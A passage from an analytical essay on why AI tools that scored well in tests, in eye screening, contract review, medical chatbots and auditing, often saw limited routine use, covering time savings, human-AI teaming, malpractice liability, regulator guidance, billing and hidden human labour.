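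The system is spreading, though slowly compared with the need. In 2024 Google announced partnerships with three companies to offer it across India and Thailand. The goal is 6 million free screenings over ten years, an average of 600,000 a year for both countries, while Thailand alone has 4.5 million people with diabetes. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) describes a test in a mobile service for First Nations people in Western Australia, where the system found every referable case with a specificity near 95%. The system is in routine use at Aravind, which began screening with it about four years after ophthalmologists started grading images for the original network.

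### How lawyers spend their time

In the Thai clinics the tested task was clearly central to the job, because nobody could screen a patient without reading the photograph. It is less clear how central the tested task was to legal work. In March 2011 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software" over an article about document review, in which lawyers sort through documents to find those they must hand over in a lawsuit. Whether software could replace these lawyers depends on how much of their time they spend on document review.

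For *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Remus, a law professor, and Levy, an economist, obtained data from 2012 to early 2015 from a company that checks legal invoices for corporate clients. Law firms had coded each piece of work by type, and Remus and Levy grouped the 114 codes into 13 tasks. They then interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers to judge how far software could reduce the hours spent on each task over roughly the next decade.

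The table gives their figures for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column multiplies each share of hours by the assumed reduction.

| Expected effect of software | Tasks | Share of hours | Assumed reduction | Saving, as share of all hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, document drafting, case administration, due diligence, legal research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
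| Light | Court work, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, other communication, negotiation, document management | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |
| All tasks | | 99.8% | | 13.8% |

Remus and Levy applied the reductions to hours from 2014 alone and got a total reduction of 13%. They estimated that if firms adopted all the technology over five years, demand for lawyers' hours would fall by about 2.5% a year, provided the amount of legal work stayed the same. That would be a substantial gain in productivity, but well short of replacing the profession. Levy later criticised the popular view that once software can do one piece of a job, "the rest of the job is toast", according to Harvard Medical School.

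The estimate is rough. The 85% was a deliberately high guess. The 19% came from a study of document handling at a bank, and the 5% from a study of electronic medical records and doctors' productivity. Legal analysis and strategy accounts for 5.4 of the 13.8 points, so the total depends heavily on whether the bank study's findings apply to how lawyers think through a case.

The invoices also leave out lawyers who work alone, about 40% of the American profession, and the contract lawyers whom clients hired cheaply for document review. They probably understate research time, because clients dislike paying for it and firms may bill those hours under another heading. Firms had moved much of their document review elsewhere before the data begin, so the 4.1% is a poor measure of how much review the whole legal system needed. It better reflects how much the software could save a large law firm, which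 is what matters when that firm decides whether to buy it.

The general limit is simple to work out. If a task takes a share p of someone's time, and software leaves a fraction r of that task for the person to do, the saving is p × (1 − r). Take a lawyer who works 50 hours a week and spends five of them, or 10%, checking contracts:

| What the software does | Hours still spent on contracts | Hours saved | Share of the week saved |
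| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Works instantly, but the lawyer spends two hours checking the results | 2 | 3 | 6% |
| Works instantly and needs no checking | 0 | 5 | 10% |

Better software cannot save this lawyer more than 10% of their working time, because it does not affect the other 45 hours. In LawGeex's test the software was about 200 times as fast as the lawyers, but if it were only 20 times as fast, this lawyer would lose less than 15 minutes a week. The time needed to check the output matters far more than that difference in speed.

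This limit applies to hours of work, not necessarily to other benefits. A specialist can read a retinal photograph quickly, yet Thai patients waited weeks for the result. Software that removes such a bottleneck can greatly shorten the wait while saving hardly any labour. Cheaper contract review may also lead clients to order more of it, such as checks of every supplier contract instead of only the largest.

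Remus and Levy's categories are also out of date. They put legal writing, which took 11.4% of hours, among the tasks that software would barely affect, but language models now draft legal text. Legal writing, document drafting, research and analysis together took up about 45% of the hours at large firms. Software that halved the time for all four would save nearly 23% of a lawyer's week, far more than any contract classifier of the 2010s could have saved. This calculation doesn't show whether current tools do halve the time once the lawyer has checked the citations.

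### People with the system, and people without it

Tests in the 2010s mostly set software against professionals. Eric Topol, who directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute, told Fortune (2020) that such contests were contrived, because doctors would still review anything serious that the software reported. A hospital needs to compare doctors who use the software with doctors who don't. Scoring the software and the doctors separately doesn't provide that comparison.

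Suppose that a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and the software in 90, divided as follows:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 74 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong | 16 | 4 |

A doctor who always knew whether to trust the software or their own judgment would get 96 cases right. One who always followed the software would get 90. One who followed it in a random half of their disagreements would get 85, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the software alone.

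*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, such as judging whether an image is fake. Results were more promising when people and AI created something together. Combinations did best when the people were better at the task than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when its advice was wrong.

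The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they tested earlier systems. For a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge, the relevant comparison is between doctors using AI and doctors alone, and the average result was favourable. Headlines about the study instead stressed that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The favourable average gives the third premise some general support, but an average over many tasks is a weak guide to any particular product.

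**Over-reliance** means following wrong advice. In the example above, it puts at risk the six cases that the doctor would have got right alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

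This was a laboratory exercise with no patients at risk, so the effect may be smaller in practice. It would also be harder to notice, because when a doctor follows a wrong suggestion, the records show only that the doctor and the software agreed.

The opposite mistake is to ignore correct advice, which wastes the 16 cases where only the software is right. Bean and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever sources they normally would. They also gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots.

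| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Volunteers who used chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. They often left out details a doctor would have asked about. But the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, and many users did not include it in their final answer.

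The volunteers were acting out someone else's symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe their own more fully. The chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study is still the clearest demonstration that a model's own score can predict very poorly how its users will do, because the chatbots performed almost perfectly when given the written case, yet the people using them did no measurably better than people without a chatbot.

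Alert fatigue occurs when staff who receive many false alarms gradually learn to dismiss alerts, including the correct ones. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, overwhelmed staff at Duke University's hospital had learned to ignore an early system of pop-up sepsis warnings. In 2016 Duke began a project to replace it with more selective alerts sent to specialised rapid-response nurses, who then contacted the doctors.

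At Michigan, the first version of Epic's sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases. If staff acted on only half of the alerts, chosen more or less at random, the model would lead them to act on about 17% of cases, though its measured sensitivity would still be 33%.

### Training and interfaces

A defender of these systems could object that the test scores were accurate and that the failures were ordinary management problems, the fault of the people who installed the systems. Better-trained nurses would take better photographs, a better interface would help patients report their symptoms, and a hospital that sent its alerts to the right person would have fewer of them ignored.

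There is much truth in this. The Thai team cut unnecessary referrals by changing a rule, and Duke changed who received its alerts as well as how it generated them. How results are displayed can matter as much as the rules for using them. In a 2019 study of Google's eye-disease algorithm by Sayres and colleagues, retina specialists who saw its grades were more accurate than either the algorithm or unaided specialists. But adding a heat map of the suspicious areas to the same algorithm's grades made doctors less accurate on healthy eyes.

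*It depends* (2024), a study of how to configure clinical AI, found that settings such as the alert threshold and the kind of explanation need to vary with the type of clinic, the user's expertise and the patient. If so, an interface that works for retina specialists may need changing for village nurses, and a good result with one group does not show how well the other will do.

The objection is less convincing as a defence of the argument from test results to practical use, which requires people to perform better with the system and training they will actually get. If better training would fix the problem, a trial with trained users should show it, and until someone runs one, the claim is only a forecast. If no such trial were required, a maker could explain away any bad result by saying that the users needed more training.

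The remedies also take staff time, since specialists have to review rejected images and nurses have to leave patients for retraining. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) reports that expanding medical AI in rural India means fitting it into the routines of health workers who are already stretched. Some obstacles have also persisted despite years of experience. Aravind's staff had access to eye drops, repeat photographs and ophthalmologists, but the system still rejected a fifth of the images.

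## Responsibility for errors and acceptance by regulators

A hospital may hesitate to rely on a system it already owns, even if the system is accurate and suits its staff, because someone has to take responsibility for its errors. The fourth premise in the argument that good test results lead to routine use is that someone will take this responsibility and that regulators will accept the system's output.

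This premise combines three requirements. Legal liability determines who pays compensation when an error harms someone. Professional duty is what a licensed doctor, lawyer or auditor must do personally, whatever tools they use. Regulatory acceptance means that an inspector or a court treats the machine's output as adequate evidence. Any one of these can block a system. For example, a medical regulator might discipline a doctor for mistakes made with AI even if an insurer covers them. An audit tool that harms nobody is of little use if inspectors disregard its results.

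### Following or rejecting AI advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined when an American doctor would be liable for following or rejecting AI advice. There was essentially no case law on medical AI, so they applied ordinary malpractice law. Under that law, a doctor is liable if the treatment injures the patient and falls below the standard of care, which is roughly the care a competent doctor in the same speciality would provide.

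Their example, as Dai and Singh (2021) describe it, was a patient with ovarian cancer. The standard dose of the drug bevacizumab was 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but an AI system might recommend 75 mg. For simplicity, the table assumes that one dose is right for the patient and the other does harm.

| AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | The patient | Doctor probably liable? |
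| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | No |
| Higher dose | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | Yes |
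| Higher dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |

Both cases of liability involve a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose and harmed the patient. What the AI recommended makes no difference.

Liability law gives doctors an incentive to reject an AI's advice even when it is usually right. Suppose the AI recommends a higher dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 10 patients and could be liable for all 10, while a doctor who always rejects it harms 90 and is probably liable for none.

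Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI was "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in Ridley, *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). A system that only confirms standard care may still save time. But a system that is better than doctors must sometimes disagree with them, and on this analysis doctors then have a legal reason to ignore it. Price and colleagues also warned that the standard of care could change quickly, since it depends partly on what other doctors do.

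### How mock jurors judged doctors

American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and they may not reason as legal scholars do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios based on the ovarian cancer case, all of which ended in harm to the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

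Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Average rating | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–2024 |
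| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 6.07 as "60.07", which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The third row is not well below the fourth in any of the four groups, as it would be if the 2019 analysis described how people judge these cases. In 2020 the Americans rated accepting nonstandard advice as somewhat more reasonable than rejecting it. Both teams concluded that malpractice law need not be a barrier to doctors following AI.

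This is fairly good evidence against the fear that jurors will punish doctors for following nonstandard AI advice, but weaker evidence about real lawsuits, since participants read one short case and heard no expert witnesses. The test that found accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice "statistically equivalent" also allowed a generous margin of half a standard deviation. The protection from accepting standard advice seems to have shrunk. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting it fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, though differences between the two samples might explain some of the drop.

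Neither experiment had a group of doctors who used no AI, so they can't show whether a hospital raises its doctors' legal risk by installing a system. A study led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University included such a group and asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

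AI's effect on a radiologist's legal risk also depends on how it changes the number of bleeds the radiologist misses. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 bleeds, and that the jurors' percentages are the chance of losing a lawsuit over each one. Without AI, the radiologist would lose about 56 lawsuits. If the AI flagged 80 of the 100 bleeds, the other 20 would lead to about 10 losses, and each correct flag the radiologist dismissed would add an average of 0.75 losses. The radiologist would have to dismiss more than 61 of the 80 correct flags to lose more lawsuits than without AI. The true margin is smaller, because this calculation leaves out any bleeds that the radiologist would have caught alone but misses because the AI didn't flag them.

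Hospitals can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with AI. When Bernstein's team told participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed fell from a half to a third. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 people in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

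Reading every scan twice takes up time that the software might have saved. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, also pointed out that radiologists now have a reason not to disagree with AI, which leads to extra tests for patients. Price and colleagues feared nearly the opposite, that doctors would ignore good advice. Both could happen, because a doctor might readily order another scan after an alert but refuse to prescribe five times the usual dose.

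### Who pays for a medical error

Researchers have had to rely on experiments instead of court records because there are so few relevant cases. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software. It found that traditional product liability rules make it hard to hold developers responsible, partly because software is intangible and opaque. Patients who cannot easily win against the developer have more reason to sue the doctor or the hospital.

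Developers have legal reasons to keep the doctor in charge. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that developers can reduce the risk of litigation by stating in marketing and training materials that a tool should not replace independent medical judgement. Publicity about machines that beat doctors conflicts with that message. A developer can instead accept liability for its product's errors, as the maker of IDx-DR did, but that was unusual.

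American malpractice law is also moving away from the rule Price and colleagues relied on. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that gives less weight to customary practice and more to reasonable care, according to Medical Economics (2025). If courts adopt it, a doctor who rejects good AI advice could be less confident that following custom is a defence.

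Who pays is clearer in England. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, remain responsible for choosing suitable tools and training staff, and are liable when an employee uses AI negligently. A trust can try to recover the money from the developer, which is much easier if the purchase contract provides for it. The patient still has to prove that the negligence caused the harm.

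NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, says that its indemnity covers AI used in NHS patients' care even if staff don't follow approved processes. The indemnity does not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. NHS staff therefore seldom have good reason to avoid AI for fear of having to pay compensation themselves.

A doctor who is indemnified against claims can still lose their licence. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which can suspend doctors or strike them off, has received referrals about misuse of AI.

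eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends and indemnifies doctors, argued in 2026 that doctors should not automatically bear liability for tools that others develop or supply. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one respondent asked "who will take the blame????" and another thought that AI would be more welcome if someone removed the litigation risk. Such fears can affect what doctors do even if mock jurors are more forgiving than doctors expect.

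### What audit inspectors would accept

A pressing question for auditors in the 2010s was whether inspectors would accept a tool's output as audit evidence. Eilifsen and colleagues studied this in Norway, first interviewing the heads of professional practice, who are responsible for audit methods, at five international firms. They then surveyed 216 people, mostly partners and managers, about 109 audits of 2017 accounts.

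| Use of analytics | Audits, out of 109 |
| --- | --- |
| None at any stage | 28 |
| Testing journal entries | 74 |
| Assessing fraud risk | 19 |
| Clustering and similar statistical grouping | 10 |
| Statistical regression | 9 |
| Text mining | 3 |

Teams used Microsoft Excel 60% of the time when they used an analytic tool. Ordinary use of analytics was probably even lower than these figures suggest, because the firms had chosen about a quarter of the audits expecting them to use analytics heavily.

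On a scale from 1 to 7, the auditors' average agreement that analytics improved audit quality was 5.44, and their average agreement that they were personally hesitant to use it was 2.93. People may overrate their employer's favoured tools in a survey, but it is hard to attribute the low use to dislike.

The heads of practice worried that a firm using analytics could find out that its evidence was inadequate only after signing off the accounts. Norway's Financial Supervisory Authority had given no guidance on analytics, and had told several firms that it would form an opinion after inspecting completed audits. All five firms had told their teams not to use analytics as the only evidence in audits subject to the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. None required teams to use, or even pilot, advanced tools.

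Audit teams mostly used the output of analytics to supplement other evidence, which removes much of the financial case for it. If the traditional tests of an account take 40 hours and the analytics takes 10, replacing the tests saves 30 hours, while doing both adds 10 hours.

Regulators were only one reason for low use. Teams used analytics an average of 14 times per audit for clients won in 2016 or 2017, compared with six times for existing clients. Firms had promised analytics when bidding for the new work, and as one participant put it, "then you just have to use it". The same regulators inspected both groups, so uncertainty about inspections cannot explain the difference. There were only 14 new clients, though, and changing an established audit costs more than designing a new one.

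Analytics was also more common where the client's computer systems were highly integrated, with 11 uses per audit against six elsewhere. Use varied widely between firms too. The firm that trained its audit teams extensively averaged 11.7 uses per audit, while one that preferred to let other countries test new tools first averaged 4.6. One partner said people knew they should use analytics but waited a bit because they were unsure how to use it, knew it was costly and did not know what inspectors would say.

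Britain is a rough comparison with Norway. Its largest audit firms routinely used analytics by 2020. Public attention from the FRC, the UK regulator, may have helped, but these firms also had larger clients than those in the study of Norwegian audits, and three more years to adopt analytics.

### Guidance on AI in audits

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has since published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers generative AI (mainly language models) and agents that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. ACCA, in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC did not issue it in response to failures it had found in audits.

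The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. The output may be deficient, for instance because a model invents or omits information. An auditor may misunderstand a sound output and so misuse it. Or the firm's method may fail to meet auditing standards even when the output is sound and the auditor uses it as the method specifies. Because of this third risk, accuracy alone does not make a tool acceptable. A perfect summary of a contract is inadequate if the standards require evidence that the contract cannot provide, such as proof that the client delivered the goods.

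Testing individual answers would miss some of the risks. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and combine the results. The tool may judge each control correctly and still rate the controls as a whole too highly, because nobody asked it to look for weaknesses that several of them share. In an agent, a small early error can grow as later steps build on it, and repeatedly compressing the instructions to save space can distort the original goal.

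The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four kinds of safeguard: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms must use professional judgement to decide how much of each they need. The guidance includes worked examples, such as summarising board minutes, but does not guarantee that inspectors will accept a particular tool. The human auditor remains accountable. Firms now know much better what to document, but they still cannot be certain that their judgement will satisfy an inspector.

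ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) advises auditors to start with the examples in the guidance because the full document takes time to digest. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, many audit firms outside the leading group are still waiting to adopt AI. They are weighing costs, regulation and the effect of automation on careers, so clearer guidance removes only one of their reasons for waiting.

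### Lawyers who must check and software that cannot practise

Lawyers had a duty to check their court filings long before AI. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires reasonable inquiry into the law behind a filing, and a lawyer who signs one cannot pass that duty to a software supplier. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied existing duties such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts to generative AI. It said that how much checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

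Legal software that directly serves the public faces another obstacle, because American states prohibit people without a law licence from practising law. DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", planned in early 2023 to have its AI tell a defendant in traffic court, through an earpiece, what to say. Its founder, Joshua Browder, cancelled the demonstration and said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

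In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay on different grounds, alleging that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performed as well as a lawyer unless it had evidence. The Commission's case concerned the first premise, that a test supports the claimed ability. This was separate from the licensing rules that had blocked the courtroom demonstration, and satisfying one requirement would not necessarily have satisfied the other.

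Courts have punished lawyers for failing to check AI output, but have not generally banned the use of AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper.

Later penalties were often heavier. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where the lawyers had used specialist legal products as well as a general chatbot. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, because she thought fines were not deterring the practice.

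By November 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 500 decisions worldwide involving invented material. Many of these decisions concerned people who represented themselves and had no professional licence to lose. The count shows that the problem is widespread, but the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases is unknown, because nobody knows how many such filings there are and courts find only some of the errors.

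### Was liability a cause or an excuse?

Lawyers' behaviour is strong evidence that liability was not the main obstacle, because their use of AI rose without a change in the rules. The jump in the ABA's 2024 survey came just after the publicity about *Mata*, by which time the risk of punishment had become far more visible. Lawyers had the same duty to check filings as before, but the tools could now draft and summarise.

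Lawyers' stated reasons support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Accuracy was their most common concern in 2019. Liability makes errors more expensive for lawyers, so concern about accuracy is hard to separate from concern about liability, but a more accurate tool would have eased both.

Most of the non-users in the 2020 American survey of radiologists also had the more basic objection that they saw no benefit in AI, and no change in malpractice law would have altered that. In Europe, reported use more than doubled between 2018 and early 2024, even though courts had still decided very little about medical AI. Some radiologists may have used fear of lawsuits as a respectable reason to refuse a tool they did not want, but the surveys can't show how many.

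The best evidence that responsibility for errors helped keep AI out of routine practice comes from audit. The Norwegian firms had told their teams not to rely on analytics alone in audits under the US regulator, which directly reduced the tools' value. Even there, teams used analytics much more when they had promised it to a client.

Responsibility for errors seems to have affected how far professionals relied on AI more than whether they used it. A radiologist can consult a system and still read every scan, and a lawyer can have one draft a brief and still read every case it cites. Courts can relax the demand for full checking, as they did when they approved predictive coding, which uses machine learning to rank documents by their relevance to a lawsuit. Where professionals must still check everything, the time this takes limits how much the software can save.

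## Payment, competition and hidden labour

Someone has to pay for the time spent checking a system's output as well as for the software. The fifth premise in the argument from test to use is that the gain is worth this cost to whoever pays. A rival explanation for the 2010s is that good products disappeared for commercial reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a lawsuit or a stronger competitor.

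### The cost of a checked case

Suppose a lawyer costs a company $120 an hour, or $2 a minute, and takes an hour to review a contract. Software can review the same contract in seconds for $20. If the lawyer has to check the software's work, the company saves money only when the check takes less than 50 minutes.

| Way of working | Lawyer's time | Lawyer's cost | Software | Total per contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
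| Lawyer alone | 60 minutes | $120 | $0 | $120 |
| Software, then the lawyer rereads everything | 50 minutes | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| Software, then the lawyer reads only the flagged clauses | 15 minutes | $30 | $20 | $50 |

A lawyer who rereads everything saves ten minutes, which just covers the price of the software. The software saves money only if checking takes less than 50 minutes, which is the original 60 minutes minus the software's price divided by the lawyer's cost per minute (20 ÷ 2).

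Reading only the flagged clauses seems to save $70 per contract, but the lawyer will not notice problems the software missed. If one extra serious mistake gets through in every 50 contracts, at an average cost of $3,500, the expected loss is also $70 per contract, which cancels the saving. To judge whether the quick check is safe, a buyer needs to know how often the software misses something serious, which a combined score like LawGeex's doesn't show.

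### Who keeps the saving

A system can make work cheaper for the client and still be a bad purchase for the organisation that uses it. Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour and a contract review takes three hours, so the client pays $1,200. If software cuts the review to one hour, the client pays $400. The firm has paid for the software and also loses $800 in revenue, unless it can fill the two free hours with other paid work. A busy firm can do this easily, but a firm whose junior lawyers are already idle has no other work to give them.

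If the firm charged a fixed fee of $1,200, it would still collect the full fee and would save the two hours. A company's own legal department also keeps the saving, because it pays its lawyers salaries. These departments were LawGeex's main customers.

Hourly billing was probably not the main obstacle to lawyers' use of AI in the 2010s, since it was still the norm in 2024, when American lawyers' reported use of AI jumped. Clients also dislike paying for legal research, as Remus and Levy noted, so firms can't always charge for the hours it takes, and software that shortens unpaid research costs them no revenue. Auditors commonly agree a fee in advance and could profit from any hours they saved, yet they too were slow to adopt advanced analytics.

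In American medicine, payment depends heavily on procedure codes. A clinic enters a code for each service on its insurance claim, and the insurer pays an amount linked to that code. If an AI system doesn't have its own code, a hospital usually receives the same fee for reading a scan with or without it. The hospital then has to recover the software's cost in some other way, such as by saving staff time.

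Suppose the software costs $25 per examination and a new billing code pays $45. Before counting any effect on staff time, a hospital that examines 5,000 patients a year would gain $100,000 with the code and lose $125,000 without it, though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

A billing code therefore rewards use whether or not patients benefit, as computer-aided mammography shows. But a code doesn't guarantee use, and most of the billable AI procedures that Wu and colleagues counted had very few claims, though none of their codes was more than 18 months old.

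### Hidden labour

Hidden labour is human work that a demonstration does not show. Some of it happens before a product goes on sale, as when doctors trained Watson for Oncology, and the developer can spread its cost over all later customers. Work on each case is a bigger commercial problem because its cost grows with every new customer.

ScaleFactor, a company in Austin, Texas, sold automated bookkeeping to small businesses. Roberts's *ScaleFactor Raises $30 Million to Expand Robot Bookkeeper Service, Eyes Loan Market* (2019) reports founder Kurt Rathmann's claim that the software did a bookkeeper's job every seven seconds instead of 12 times a year. ScaleFactor raised $103 million from investors, $90 million of it in 2019, according to Silicon Hills News. In June 2020 the company announced that it was closing. Rathmann said the pandemic had eliminated almost half of its $7 million in annual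 recurring revenue.

Forbes then interviewed 15 former employees and executives. According to Moguldom's account of the investigation, they said people had done most of the work by hand, at the Austin headquarters or in the Philippines. Some customers said their books came back full of mistakes, which they had to correct themselves or pay accountants to fix.

The pandemic can't be the whole explanation. Tech Brew's *ScaleFactor Reportedly Struggled to Develop Software Promised to Customers* (2020) notes that in January 2020 the company had already switched to matching businesses with accountants. It laid off 40 people in February, leaving 100. Before the layoffs, its revenue was roughly $50,000 per employee, not much more than an American bookkeeper's salary. That revenue also had to cover contractors, offices and marketing.

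Former employees and unhappy customers may exaggerate, and nobody has published how much of the work the software did. ScaleFactor's use of people was also partly public. Stripes, one of its investors, described the product as artificial intelligence "combined with a workforce", though it also contrasted ScaleFactor with "human-led bookkeeping services".

Tech Brew distinguishes companies that use people to improve a working AI system from those that use people to imitate one. It gives the contractors who transcribed recordings for voice assistants as an example of the first. The distinction is sound, but it can be hard to apply to a young company, which may sincerely expect its software to take over the work. A useful sign is whether human time per case falls as the company gains customers.

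LawGeex had a milder version of the problem. According to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex*, the company first hoped its technology would do nearly all the work. Its corporate clients wanted more assurance, so it hired people to check the reviews. It also helped clients write playbooks, which set out the contract terms a company will accept.

When clients pay for this service, the supplier bears the cost of checking. If a LawGeex checker cost $1 a minute and spent 15 minutes on each contract, $15 of a $20 price would go on checking. Artificial Lawyer points out that investors like software because it is easy to sell to more customers, whereas a team of lawyers is much harder to expand. LawGeex's 2018 test timed the software alone, so it is a poor guide to the speed or cost of the service that large clients later bought.

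In 2022 LawGeex split its business in two. It kept its own name for the business serving large companies and created Superlegal, a lighter service closer to the original idea, for companies with no lawyers of their own. Its chief executive, Noory Bechor, estimated that about a third of its roughly 105 staff would leave. He also said that the business serving large companies had become profitable, so the split does not show that the paid checkers had made that business unworkable.

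In September 2023 LegalSifter, a competitor, announced that it had acquired LawGeex's "enterprise business", but the deal covered only a group of dozens of client companies (LegalSifter, 2023). LegalSifter openly sells a combination of AI and human expertise. It evidently thought these clients would keep paying for contract software supported by human experts, so the sale is poor evidence that LawGeex's software was inaccurate.

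### ROSS Intelligence and Westlaw

ROSS Intelligence looks like the best example of a product that ended for reasons unrelated to its quality. It began in 2014 as a University of Toronto team's entry in an IBM student competition to find uses for Watson. Users typed legal questions in plain English, and the software answered with passages from court opinions.

In May 2016 ROSS Intelligence (2016) announced that the American law firm BakerHostetler would license its product for the firm's bankruptcy team, which had close to 50 of the firm's more than 940 lawyers. A week later, Addady's *Meet Ross, the World's First Robot Lawyer* (2016), published in Fortune, described the software as an "artificially intelligent attorney" that had "just got a job". The licence was a real sale, but neither the announcement nor the article gave figures on how often the team used the software. Other firms, including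 Latham & Watkins, also subscribed, according to the ABA Journal.

To train its software, ROSS needed legal questions paired with good answers. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, had a huge stock of suitable material. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS's request for a licence because ROSS was a competitor, according to Tobitt's *Thomson Reuters wins 'fair use' AI copyright ruling* (2025).

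ROSS then hired a company called LegalEase to produce about 25,000 memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the appeal judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes each memo as containing a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which LegalEase's writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the points of law in a case. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's software therefore also depended on hidden labour, much of it done by Westlaw's editors.

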